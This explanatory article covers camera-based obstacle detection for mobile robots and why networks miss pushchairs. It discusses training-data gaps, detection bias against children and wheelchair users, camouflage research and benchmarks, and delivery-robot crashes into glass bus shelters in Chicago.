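# Adversarial patches and camouflage in camera-based obstacle detection for mobile robots

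## How does a robot find obstacles with a camera, and why is a pushchair a hard case?

Camera-based obstacle detection uses ordinary colour images to find the people and objects a moving machine must avoid. Robots that deliver parcels along pavements, scrub station floors or patrol car parks rely on it to varying degrees, often alongside other sensors. Cameras are cheap and light, and they record colour and texture, which help to tell a child from a bollard. A neural network interprets the images. Engineers first train it on images in which people have marked the objects by hand, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its output matches those markings.

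Sometimes the network fails to report an object in front of the camera, which engineers call a false negative, or a miss. A false alarm only makes the robot stop unnecessarily, but a miss can cause a collision because the later stages of the software get no signal to brake.

Pushchairs (called "strollers" in American English and in many datasets) are hard to detect because they are low, they come in many shapes and fabrics, and the background shows through their frames. The child inside cannot move out of the robot's way. Pushchairs are also scarce in the images used to train networks, and some of the best-known datasets exclude them from scoring.

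### From camera frame to wheel command

Obstacle detection begins with a camera frame, which is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. A 1024 by 2048 street image, a common size in driving research, has about 2.1 million pixels. Many systems shrink the frame before processing to save computing time, and small objects lose much of their detail as a result.

The network then turns the numbers into labels. In semantic segmentation, every pixel receives a class such as pavement, person or wall. For each pixel *i* the network computes one score per class, *s_c(i)*, and the pixel takes the class with the highest score:

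label(*i*) = argmax over *c* of *s_c(i)*

Engineers fix the list of classes before training, so the model still labels a pixel on an object outside the list with whichever listed class scores highest.

Object detection produces a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. The software discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more objects, so someone has to choose a balance between the two for every detector in service.

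Convolutional networks compute each image feature from a small neighbourhood of pixels, which widens layer by layer. Transformers divide the image into regions and let every region influence every other from the first layer.

To plan a path, the robot must convert labels in the image into positions on the floor. If the floor is flat and the camera sits at height *h*, a pixel at an angle θ below the horizontal corresponds to a floor point at distance *d* = *h* / tan θ. For a camera half a metre up, a pixel 14 degrees below the horizontal corresponds to a point 2 metres ahead. A typical program marks the cells of a map as free where it finds floor and as occupied where an object meets the floor. It widens each occupied area by half the robot's width, searches for a path through the remaining free space, and computes wheel speeds from that path. If there is no path, or if an occupied cell lies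 within braking distance, the program stops the robot. It repeats this cycle several times a second.

Now suppose the network labels a pushchair 2 metres away as pavement. The line of sight through a pixel on the seat, 25 centimetres above the ground, would reach the ground at 4 metres if the pushchair were not there. The formula therefore places free pavement at 4 metres, and the map shows open ground where the pushchair stands and beyond it. The path planner, though working correctly, uses this map and steers the robot into the pushchair.

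Some robots act on the labels more directly. In *GuideTWSI*, Hwang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged guide robot for blind pedestrians that stops when a segmentation network finds truncated domes in the camera image. These are the rows of round bumps that warn of a kerb or platform edge. The robot stopped successfully in 96.15% of trials. Domes lie flat on the ground and accessibility rules prescribe their size and spacing, so they are an easier target than pushchairs, whose appearance is not regulated in this way.

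Errors can enter this chain at several points, and missed detections are often the largest source. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) tested this with video of real pedestrians and a simulated robot. Its YOLOv8m-Pose detector, which marks people's joints as well as their outlines, found 43% of the annotated pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another. Missing people entirely caused more perception error than putting them in the wrong place. The cameras looked down from a height, which makes figures small and unfamiliar, so the percentages do not carry over to a robot's own viewpoint. Image size also mattered. These results came from images 1280 pixels wide, whereas in a small preliminary trial at the detector's default of 640 pixels, no model made more than five detections in any scene.

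### How researchers count misses, and how averages hide them

Researchers compare a network's output with the hand-drawn markings, called the ground truth. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the prediction and ground truth share divided by the area they cover together. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. In segmentation, researchers compute the IoU of each class over all the test images, then average over the classes to get the mean IoU (mIoU).

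For a robot the more telling number is the miss rate, the share of real objects that the detector did not find. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, give the standard form:

miss rate = 1 − TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of real objects found and FN the number missed. An object counts as found if the intersection over union (IoU) of its true box and a predicted box exceeds 50%. If a pushchair fills a box 40 pixels wide and 60 high, a predicted box of the same size placed 10 pixels too far to the left has an IoU of 0.60, so the pushchair counts as found. At 15 pixels the IoU drops to 0.45 and the pushchair counts as missed, although a robot would quite possibly have braked for it. A benchmark miss therefore does not necessarily mean that the pushchair is absent from the robot's map.

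Averages over pixels err much further in the opposite direction. The same pushchair covers at most 2,400 pixels, or 0.11% of a 1024 by 2048 image. If the network misses it entirely, pixel accuracy on that image falls by 0.11 percentage points, say from 96.00% to 95.89%. The mIoU is hardly more sensitive. If a test set had a million pixels of people, with pushchairs counted as people, and the network got everything else right, missing this one pushchair would lower the person class's score by 0.24 points and the average over 19 classes by about 0.01.

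*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) measured how much coarse resolution alone lowers accuracy on real street images. The team reduced the resolution of the correct label maps by a factor of 16 and scored them against the originals, as if a flawless but coarse network had produced them. Road still scored 97.8%, but people scored 81.0% and poles only 50.9%. People fell to 63.5% on a version of IoU that gives each individual the same weight whatever their size in the picture. The lost pixels came disproportionately from small figures, which count for less in the ordinary score. The thin tubes of a pushchair frame resemble poles.

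### What the training data hold

Cityscapes also shows how pushchairs get left out of training. The dataset contains 5,000 finely labelled images recorded from a car in 50 cities. Its class definitions put "buggies" in a class called "dynamic", along with movable rubbish bins, luggage, animals, chairs and tables. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists this class as void and excluded from every evaluation. Cordts and colleagues also ignored void pixels when training their baseline networks, so those pixels produced no corrections to the networks.

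A network that learns under these rules can label a pushchair as pavement without penalty, both in training and in the final score. The markings are still in the files, and a robot maker could choose to train on them. However, a ready-made network's high Cityscapes score does not measure how well it recognises pushchairs.

Babies belong to the class "person", so the visible part of a child in a pushchair counts as a person, but the seat around it does not. Wheelchair users belong to "rider", along with cyclists and skateboarders, and that class is included in the score. No definition mentions the wheelchair itself, but going by the wording of the catch-all class "dynamic", which includes buggies, it would probably belong there.

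The other standard reference, nuScenes, has an explicit label for each. Two cars recorded it in Boston and Singapore, in 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, and annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around objects of 23 classes. A data card entitled *NuScenes Dataset* reproduces the official counts:

| Class | Boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 17.86% |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.18% |
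| Stroller | 1,072 | 0.09% |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 0.04% |
| All classes | 1,166,187 | 100% |

There are 194 boxes around adults for each box around a pushchair, and the pushchair boxes show far fewer distinct pushchairs than their number suggests. The nuScenes annotators labelled two frames per second and followed each object through its scene (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*), so a pushchair that stays in view for 20 seconds yields about 40 boxes. If every pushchair stayed in view that long, the 1,072 boxes would come from only about 27 pushchairs. The true number is surely higher, since most objects enter and leave the picture, but it is far below a thousand. A network therefore has few designs, colours and backgrounds from which to learn what pushchairs look like in general.

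The official competitions then discard these boxes. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the organisers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten classes for detection. Stroller and wheelchair both became void. Scarcity can't fully explain the exclusions, because the "pushable pullable" class (shopping trolleys, luggage and rubbish bins) also became void despite having 24,605 boxes. These objects may matter little to a car on a road, but they are a large part of what a robot encounters each day in a shopping centre or station.

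In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) retrained existing detectors on 18 nuScenes classes, including previously neglected ones such as stroller and child. They have since extended the comparison to systems from 2026. They score detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false alarms. The table shows four of the systems. BEVFormer uses only cameras, and the other three also use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance.

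| System | Adult | Child | Stroller | Mean of 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 50.3 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 27.3 |
| DeepInteraction | 85.9 | 6.0 | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| CMT | 87.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 44.4 |
| Ma and colleagues' own system | 89.2 | 32.1 | 45.4 | 57.0 |

DeepInteraction and CMT have nearly the same scores on adults and on average, but on strollers DeepInteraction scores 30.9 and CMT scores 0.9. Because CMT's average is slightly higher, a buyer who compared only averages would pick the detector that is much worse on strollers.

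The camera-only figure of 1.1 is an average precision, which reflects false alarms and position errors as well as missed objects, so it does not mean a miss rate of 99%. A detection counts here only if its centre lies within a set distance of the true position, so a system that recognises a pushchair but misjudges how far away it is scores lower. Ma and colleagues also scored detectors on flat images, where distance plays no part. There, camera-based detectors designed for flat images reached as much as 34.5 on average over the six rarest classes, against 3.7 for the best camera-based 3D detector. Camera images therefore do contain much of the information needed to recognise these objects. Wrong labels also count as errors in this table, even when a robot would still stop, as it would for a child reported as an adult. The team suggests that one reason for this confusion is that a small child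 close to the camera looks much like a tall adult far away.

Scarce training data may hurt some types of network more than others. Ma and colleagues note that transformers need large and varied training sets to work well. In their earlier work, a transformer-based detector, TransFusion, struggled with rare classes, which they attributed to limited data. That explanation is a conjecture about particular systems, and their strongest results for rare classes on flat images came from Co-DINO, which is also a transformer.

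### The view from the pavement

Cityscapes and nuScenes were recorded from cars on the road. A delivery robot's camera sits much lower and closer to pushchairs, and films them from the front, at wheel height, against paving and shop fronts. Newer datasets come closer to this viewpoint or to the people on the pavement, though each was made for a different purpose.

GuideTWSI includes 2,466 images that Hwang and colleagues collected by steering a four-legged robot around campuses, suburbs and rural areas, with its camera tilted steeply towards the ground. They did this because existing pavement datasets mostly show the view from a walking person's height, well above that of a ground robot. The labels mark only tactile paving. *MicroVision* (2026) has 34,866 labelled objects from dense urban streets in five classes: pedestrians, cyclists, e-scooter riders, bicycles and e-scooters. Two thirds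 of these objects are classed as small. *PMMA* (2026) focuses on mobility aids and sorts pedestrians into nine categories, including a person alone in a wheelchair, a person pushing an empty wheelchair, and one person pushing another in a wheelchair. Its footage shows three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, all filmed on a single day.

None of the three has a pushchair class. *PMMA*'s labelling scheme would suit pushchairs well, because it labels the chair, occupant and pusher both as one unit and as separate parts. A robot has to avoid the whole unit, whichever part the network recognises.

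### Wheelchair users and children

Evidence on wheelchairs is the closest available substitute for evidence on pushchairs, since both put a seated person inside a wheeled frame. In 2021 Zhang, Zheng and colleagues wrote in *X-World* that people with disabilities were "currently entirely absent from large-scale datasets in computer vision and robotics". This was not literally true, since nuScenes has 503 wheelchair boxes, but networks had almost no such examples to learn from.

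Zhang and colleagues responded with a simulated city that contains wheelchair and cane users, viewed from a car and from pavement height, and with 383 real photographs and video frames from the internet. They tested Mask R-CNN, a widely used convolutional network that outlines each object. When trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, it reached an average precision of 48.8 for ordinary pedestrians in the real images and 22.5 for people in wheelchairs. When trained on Cityscapes, it reached 35.7 for pedestrians and 4.5 for people in wheelchairs. The real images include only 264 wheelchair users, but the results had the same ordering in the simulated city.

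Further training on simulated images helped only in part. The COCO network then scored 62.8 for ordinary pedestrians in the simulation but 31.3 for wheelchair users. A network trained only on the simulation did poorly on real photographs, scoring 5.1 for wheelchair users. Even in the simulation, when the team trained the network to outline the wheelchairs themselves, its score fell from 33.2 to 20.9 on wheelchair models that had not appeared in training. Pushchairs vary at least as much, from folding frames to double seats with rain covers, so one would expect a similar drop.

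Li and colleagues labelled the apparent age of pedestrians in four sets of street images and ran eight detectors over them. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The more accurate detectors missed fewer people of every age, but the relative gap between children and adults was wider. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 26.06% of children and 5.24% of adults, about a fivefold difference. At night the average miss rates rose to 63.20% for children and 37.72% for adults, though the figure for children is based on few cases. All eight detectors are old, and current ones may well do better in absolute terms.

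Li and colleagues attribute the gap between children and adults mainly to size. Children occupy smaller bounding boxes, as do the pedestrians that detectors miss. But Li and colleagues did not compare children and adults of equal size in the image, so there may be other causes, such as the small number of children in training data. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), a paper on detecting young pedestrians with thermal cameras, attributes the problem to datasets that lack age labels and show too few young people in too few conditions.

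Children in pushchairs are probably worse off than these numbers suggest. The study counted only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, which would exclude many toddlers under a hood. The parent behind the pushchair may be an unreliable safeguard. The pushchair hides the parent's legs from a camera in front, and Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that detectors miss more people when the lower body is out of sight, though they did not study pushchairs. The pushchair is also about a metre closer to the robot, so stopping for the parent may not protect the child.

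### Three ways to lose a pushchair

A network trained on few images of pushchairs may miss one even in good light against a plain wall. The chance of a miss also depends on how the object looks at that moment. Three causes of such misses need separate names because they call for different tests and remedies.

An object is camouflaged when it resembles its background in colour, texture or outline, whether or not anyone intended it to. For example, when a grey pushchair stands in front of grey concrete at dusk, the boundary between them is faint in the image, and a person glancing at the picture might overlook the pushchair too.

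A pattern coincidence is a chance arrangement of colour, pattern or light that misleads the network. A person may see the pushchair clearly while the network misses it, perhaps because the stripes on its hood line up with the shadow of a railing, or because a bar of sunlight cuts it into two shapes that match nothing in the training data. The failure depends on how the particular network responds to that combination, so another network might detect the pushchair without difficulty.

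An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded pattern computed to make a network err. The attacker usually adjusts the pattern step by step, based on the network's output. The patch can be a poster, a sticker or a print on a bag. It need not resemble the background, and people who see it may take it for decoration.

A single photograph of a missed pushchair is rarely enough to tell which cause was responsible. Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence. If the network detects the pushchair in front of a different wall, camouflage is the likely cause. If it detects the pushchair after a small change in the light or camera angle, coincidence is more plausible. If a printed pattern hides the pushchair from many angles but an ordinary print of the same size and colours does not, someone probably designed the pattern to do this.

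## Why do networks miss an object that looks like its background?

When an object resembles its background, its pixels differ little from those around it, so the network's label depends on weaker evidence, such as what usually appears in that part of the picture. The area just ahead of a robot's wheels is usually pavement. The clearest example of how this goes wrong is an early method that used only colour.

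### A rule based on colour alone

*Appearance-Based Obstacle Detection with Monocular Color Vision* (Ulrich and Nourbakhsh, 2000) describes a system that labels each pixel as ground or obstacle by its colour. Ulrich and Nourbakhsh trained it by driving the robot through its surroundings, and in an adaptive mode it kept learning the ground's colours as the robot moved. The system ran in real time with a single colour camera and worked in various places indoors and outdoors.

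The method assumes that obstacles look different from the ground. Unlike a system with a fixed list of classes, it can detect a pushchair without having been shown one before, but it mistakes a pushchair with the colours of the floor for floor. *Obstacle Detection Using Adaptive Color Segmentation and Color Stereo Homography*, published a year later in 2001, combined learned ground colours with a second source of evidence, a comparison of two camera views, for terrain that is fairly flat and roughly one colour.

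A small calculation shows how the colour rule fails. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose that the pavement has an average brightness of 0.40, that a pushchair's canopy has an average of 0.42, and that single pixels on both surfaces vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.03. The separation between the two surfaces is then

(0.42 − 0.40) / 0.03 = 0.67 standard deviations

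The obvious threshold is the midpoint between the two averages, 0.41. Each average lies only a third of a standard deviation from it, so if the variation follows a normal distribution, about 37% of pixels fall on the wrong side, compared with 50% for random guessing. With a canopy at 0.70, the averages are 10 standard deviations apart, and a midpoint threshold misclassifies about three pixels in ten million.

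In principle, a difference too faint to use in one pixel can be quite reliable when averaged over a larger area, if the pixels vary independently. The average of *n* such pixels has a standard deviation of 0.03 / √*n*. For blocks of 100 pixels that is 0.003, and the error rate for the dark canopy drops from 37% to about 0.04%.

Texture removes much of the benefit of pooling pixels. A dark stone or a fold in the fabric covers many pixels and makes them all too dark at once. If each such patch measures 10 by 10 pixels, a block of 400 pixels contains only four independent samples, and the error rate is still 25%. If the canopy repeats the pattern of the paving, a larger block mostly adds more copies of a pattern that fits both surfaces. Pooling also requires an object large enough to fill the block. Any large block placed over a frame tube three pixels wide consists mostly of background.

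Real pavement can easily vary by more than 0.02 between sun and shade or between dry and damp slabs, so a threshold strict enough to detect the canopy would also stop the robot at puddles.

Researchers therefore tried other cues. Mondal (2020), in *Camouflaged Object Detection and Tracking*, reviewed these methods and found that each works against a particular kind of resemblance. If an object matches its background in only colour or only texture, the other cue can help reveal it. If it matches in both, shading may still distinguish a rounded object from a flat surface. Shading could therefore help detect a pushchair's rounded hood, but one shading method worked poorly on dark objects, and many hoods are dark. Motion can also reveal an object that matches in colour and texture, until it slows down or stops. One tracker based on image motion had trouble when the camera moved, as it does on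 a robot approaching a parked pushchair. Mondal concluded that combinations of cues work better than any single one, and that features learned from many images work better than hand-designed ones.

### Texture, shape and broken outlines

A learned network can combine all these cues, but its training determines how much weight each one gets. The best-known early experiment suggested that networks rely on texture far more than people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed them to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people named the shape 95.9% of the time and the networks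 17.2% to 42.9% of the time, depending on the network. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, which many detectors and segmentation networks build on.

Training can reduce a network's reliance on texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object's class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, so its convolutional design evidently did not force it to rely on texture.

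Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colours and fragments of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffled them, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid. People kept 76% with the 6 by 6 grid.

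The coarse grid destroys the overall shape but leaves parts such as a wheel or a handle largely whole, while the finer grid also cuts through the parts. This older network evidently relied more on short stretches of outline than on texture or overall shape. That suggests a pushchair would be harder to recognise wherever the background interrupts its outline, for instance where the tubes of its frame appear to merge with the bars of a railing. Shuffling is only loosely comparable to camouflage, since it moves parts to the wrong places and creates false edges, whereas camouflage leaves the parts in place and hides their real edges.

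Some newer networks perform better. With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on the finer grid, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. But versions of MobileNet and EfficientNet, compact designs that suit the small computers on many robots, still depended heavily on local shape.

These experiments used pictures of single objects, and the networks only had to name the object. Two studies looked at the segmentation of street scenes, which is closer to a robot's task. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) tested ready-made networks on Cityscapes images after smoothing away surface texture while keeping the larger edges. Mask2Former, a segmentation method that can be built around different kinds of network, allows a fairly direct comparison. Its mIoU fell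 from 80.8% to 21.1% with a convolutional network and from 83.5% to 39.7% with a transformer. Both losses are severe, partly because neither network had trained on such images.

Heinert and colleagues also lowered the contrast of whole images. On average, the transformer version kept 91% of its score and the convolutional version kept 78%. This is an easier test than camouflage because lowering the contrast shrinks the difference between canopy and pavement and the texture of both surfaces in the same proportion, so a separation of 10 standard deviations stays at 10. Camouflage shrinks only the difference, so a network that performs well on low-contrast images may still miss a camouflaged pushchair.

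Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, studied what a network can learn when its training images contain only some of the cues of shape, texture and colour. They trained networks from scratch on altered versions of Cityscapes and tested them on the original scenes, converted to grey only for the network trained on grey images. The table gives the mIoU in per cent.

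| Cues in the training images | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of single pixels | 11.3 | not reported |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Everything, in grey | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Everything, in colour | 65.2 | 66.4 |

The method in the first row is similar to the colour rule, but it is learned and has to distinguish 19 classes instead of just ground and obstacle. The networks trained on texture specialised in classes that cover large areas, such as road, buildings and vegetation. Those trained on shape did better on small objects and along object borders.

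A network can recognise a large surface such as paving from its texture, but recognising a small object such as a pushchair depends more on shape. Camouflage makes the pushchair harder to detect because it weakens the outline. If the fabric also resembles paving, its texture counts as evidence for the wrong class.

The two studies differ on how much the type of network matters. Mütze and colleagues found that the cues had nearly the same order of usefulness for convolutional networks and transformers, although the transformer performed better with most of them. Heinert and colleagues found a larger gap between the two types, which may partly reflect how the makers of the ready-made networks they used had trained them. A buyer can't safely assume that a detector will resist camouflage just because it uses a transformer.

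### How context can erase a faint object

Networks also learn where things usually are. *A Survey of Semantic Segmentation* (Thoma, 2016) notes that a system can learn which positions in an image are mostly sky and which are mostly road. In driving scenes, a system can label more than 30% of the pixels correctly from this knowledge alone.

The brightness example shows what this does to a faint object. Suppose that nine out of ten pixels in the area ahead of the robot belong to pavement. To make as few errors as possible overall, the threshold should then move from the midpoint towards the canopy's side by

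shift = 0.03² × ln(9) / (difference in average brightness)

For the canopy at 0.42, the shift is 0.099, which puts the threshold at 0.51, three standard deviations above the canopy's average. The rule now labels 99.8% of the canopy's pixels as pavement, but its total error falls from 37% of all pixels to about 10% because it labels nearly all of the pavement correctly. For the canopy at 0.70, the shift is only 0.007, and the rule mislabels about one canopy pixel in a million.

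The assumption about what lies ahead therefore causes a pushchair to be missed only when it blends into its background. A real network uses much more than brightness, but if its training counts every pixel equally, that training also favours choosing the common class when the evidence is weak.

Context can also help. An adult leaning forward with both arms out makes a pushchair more likely, and a network trained on enough such scenes could use that cue. A pushchair left alone on an open forecourt lacks this cue, and the unusual setting may make the network less likely to detect it.

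### How researchers measure camouflage

In a 2016 survey, Thoma listed camouflage among the likely problems for segmentation and knew of no systematic study of it. Thoma included objects that merely happen to be hard to see as well as animals that hide, and also warned that networks learn from labels drawn by people. If an annotator overlooks a grey pushchair in front of a grey wall, the network learns to overlook it too, and a test with the same kind of labels counts the miss as correct.

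Researchers have since built datasets for camouflaged object detection, in which a network marks the pixels of a hidden object without having to name it. The most widely used is COD10K. *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (Lamdouar, Xie and Zisserman, 2023) reports that it contains 10,000 images from photography websites, of which 5,066 show camouflaged animals, with 3,040 of these for training and 2,026 for testing. Outlining an animal took up to an hour per image.

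Lamdouar and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well an object is camouflaged, given a correct outline of it. Their first score measures how closely the object matches its background. A program approximates the object using squares of 7 by 7 pixels copied from its immediate surroundings. The score is the share of the object's pixels whose copied colour is within 20% of the original. The pushchair canopy at 0.42 on pavement at 0.40 would score close to 1, because the two differ by about 5%. The canopy at 0.70 would score close to 0.

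The second score measures how hard the object's outline is to see. An edge-finding program runs on the photograph, and the score rises as the edges it finds agree less with the true outline. The outline can be hard to detect because it has no visible edge or because a busy pattern creates many other edges nearby. A striped canopy could therefore score high even if its colours differ from the pavement's.

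A weighted average of the background-match and outline scores, with 35% of the weight on the outline, agreed best with human ratings of a set of animal photographs. Its agreement was 0.42 on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), which means that it put about 71% of image pairs in the same order as people did. Used alone, neither score did better than chance, at 0.01 for background match and 0.03 for outline. On a second set, which showed boxes with textures computed to hide them, the outline score alone did as well as the average. Matching the background's colour is evidently not enough to hide an object from people if its edge remains visible.

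This agreement is moderate and concerns human vision, so a network may fail on different images. Still, a robot maker can compute the two scores for photographs of pushchairs rather than rely on opinion about how hard the pushchairs are to see.

### How well current methods find camouflaged objects

Scores on COD10K have risen steeply. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, CamoBreak, with earlier ones. It reports the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of marked pixels that belong to the object) with recall (the share of the object's pixels that are marked). The middle column of the table gives the type of pre-trained network that supplies the image features. A "foundation model" is a large network trained on very broad image collections.

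| Method | Features from | F-measure on COD10K |
|---|---|---|
| SINet (2020) | Convolutional network | 0.667 |
| RUN (2025) | Convolutional network | 0.747 |
| CamoBreak (2026) | Convolutional network | 0.814 |
| RUN (2025) | Transformer | 0.810 |
| CamoBreak (2026) | Transformer | 0.877 |
| C3Net (2025) | Foundation model | 0.852 |
| DepthSAM (2026) | Foundation model | 0.866 |
| NUN (2026) | Foundation model | 0.880 |
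| CamoBreak (2026) | Foundation model | 0.911 |

Over six years, better methods raised scores by about 15 points while still using convolutional features. Replacing those features with a foundation model's added almost 10 more points to CamoBreak's score.

This F-measure is poorly suited to robots because it gives precision more weight than recall. A method with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60 scores 0.84, while one with the two figures reversed scores 0.66. The second method would mark far more of a hidden pushchair, but it would also raise more false alarms. Every test image also contains a hidden animal, so the scores do not measure how often a method would raise a false alarm on an empty pavement, which is what a robot's camera sees most of the time.

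Small objects are still the hardest to detect. On COD10K images where every animal covers less than 5% of the picture, the transformer version of CamoBreak scored 0.817, compared with 0.947 where the animals cover at least a quarter. Much of the difficulty comes from shrinking the image. CamoBreak first processes the image at 352 by 352 pixels, then selects up to three areas and processes them again in more detail. Without this second step, its score fell to 0.705 on small animals but barely changed on large ones.

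The 40-by-60-pixel pushchair from the earlier example is far below that 5% limit. If the street image were shrunk to 352 by 352 pixels, the pushchair would measure about 7 by 21 pixels. Its frame tubes would be narrower than one pixel, and little of its outline would remain.

The method has to decide where to take close-ups, and the CamoBreak paper acknowledges that an object missed in the first pass may never get one. About a quarter of the close-up corrections made the result worse, for example by marking background that resembled the object. Each close-up also takes computing time, which leaves a moving robot less time to brake.

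The remaining gap is clearer in images with several hidden objects. On 330 such images from another dataset, NC4K, CamoBreak had a recall of 74.8% when every object counted equally regardless of size. ZoomNeXt, an earlier method, had a recall of 74.7% and a lower F-measure, so CamoBreak drew cleaner masks but recovered hardly any more of the objects.

An object that blends into its background in a single frame may stand out when it moves, so video can help a network detect it. On videos of camouflaged animals, SINet-V2, which processes each frame separately, reached an mIoU of 18.0%, while a network by Lamdouar and colleagues that combines appearance with motion reached 30.8%. Part of that gain came from training on artificial videos of camouflaged animals; without them, the network scored 23.4%. Artificial videos might also help with pushchairs, for which real examples are scarce. But even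 30.8% is a low score, and a stationary pushchair moves in the image only when the robot moves.

### Unknown obstacles and general segmentation models

Another approach looks for anything on the ground that does not belong there, without needing to recognise pushchairs. Two public benchmarks test this on roads. Lost and Found contains small hazards such as lost cargo, and SegmentMeIfYouCan tests whether a method can mark objects outside the classes its network was trained on. The approach is a more capable version of the old colour rule that uses a learned model of what a normal road looks like.

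Unknown-obstacle detection helps most with objects that are unfamiliar but conspicuous. One common technique flags pixels where the network's confidence in its best class is low. In the brightness example, where nine out of ten pixels are pavement, the network assigns a 92% probability of pavement to a typical pavement pixel and 88% to a typical pixel on the dark canopy. No sensible threshold separates the two, so the technique would miss the mislabeled canopy. Methods that use texture, shape or several frames have more information for telling them apart. Even so, a high average score on an unknown-obstacle benchmark is weak evidence that a method can detect camouflaged obstacles unless the results are broken down by how much each obstacle resembles the road.

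General segmentation models, such as Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) and its successors, offer another way around the fixed list of classes because they can outline kinds of objects that nobody listed in advance. However, they can outline a paving slab or a shadow as readily as a pushchair, so the robot needs another component to decide which outlined regions are obstacles. Camouflage detection methods that use foundation-model features score well, which suggests that broad training captures useful detail. But those methods were also trained on camouflage data, so their scores do not measure how well a general model would find a hidden pushchair without that training.

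### From animals to pushchairs

Most camouflage data show animals, and the results apply to pushchairs only in part. A faint difference in brightness or a broken outline should cause the same difficulty whether the surface is fur or polyester. The difficulty with small objects should also apply, since it comes largely from the loss of pixels. There is some evidence that the networks' performance transfers to other subjects too. CamoBreak, trained on the camouflage images, outperformed the comparison methods on most measures when Zhang and colleagues applied it to pictures of concealed defects without retraining.

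The scores themselves do not carry over to pushchairs. People collected these photographs because the animals were hard to see, whereas many pushchairs stand out clearly. The data therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a pushchair matches its background closely enough to be missed. That frequency depends on local paving, fashions in fabric and the weather.

Pushchairs also differ from animals in ways that could make them either easier or harder to detect. A suitably trained network could learn to use their wheels, their straight tubes and the adult usually behind them as cues. But the gaps in the frame show the actual background, which is a closer match than any animal's colouring. The camouflage scores may not handle this mixture of object and background well. Lamdouar and colleagues found that their scores were too low for animals partly hidden behind grass, because the grass did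 not count as part of the animal. A pushchair behind a railing would raise the same problem.

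## Which misses in public places have been traced to colour, pattern or light?

The companies behind the robots have blamed light or hard-to-see surfaces for three crashes involving delivery robots in 2026, two in Chicago and one in Tallinn. The Tallinn robot misread a traffic signal rather than missing an obstacle. The strongest evidence that an object's appearance can cause a miss comes from a car test in which US researchers changed a dummy's clothing and recorded whether the cars braked.

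To trace a miss to colour, pattern or light, an investigator needs the camera frames, the network's output for each frame and, ideally, a repeat run with one thing changed. The operator usually has this material, and press accounts of robot accidents contain almost none of it.

### Glass bus shelters in Chicago

At about 4 p.m. on 22 March 2026, a robot from Serve Robotics drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town district. Two days later, at about 8:30 a.m., a robot from its competitor Coco Robotics hit a shelter in Lincoln Park. It was cloudy and about 2 °C both times. The crashes shattered glass panels but caused no reported injuries, according to *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

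The fullest account is GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), a news article on the website of a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. In the article, Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, described a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which three internal sensors and several cameras are meant to detect what the others miss. At the shelter all three sensors, which Kashani did not name, failed at once, and the robot's video showed that the glass was difficult to see.

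Backup sensors are most useful when they fail independently. If three sensors each missed one obstacle in a hundred, and their misses were unrelated, all three would miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But clean glass can make several sensors fail together, because daylight and laser light both pass through it. The chance of a joint failure then depends mainly on how often the robot meets clean glass.

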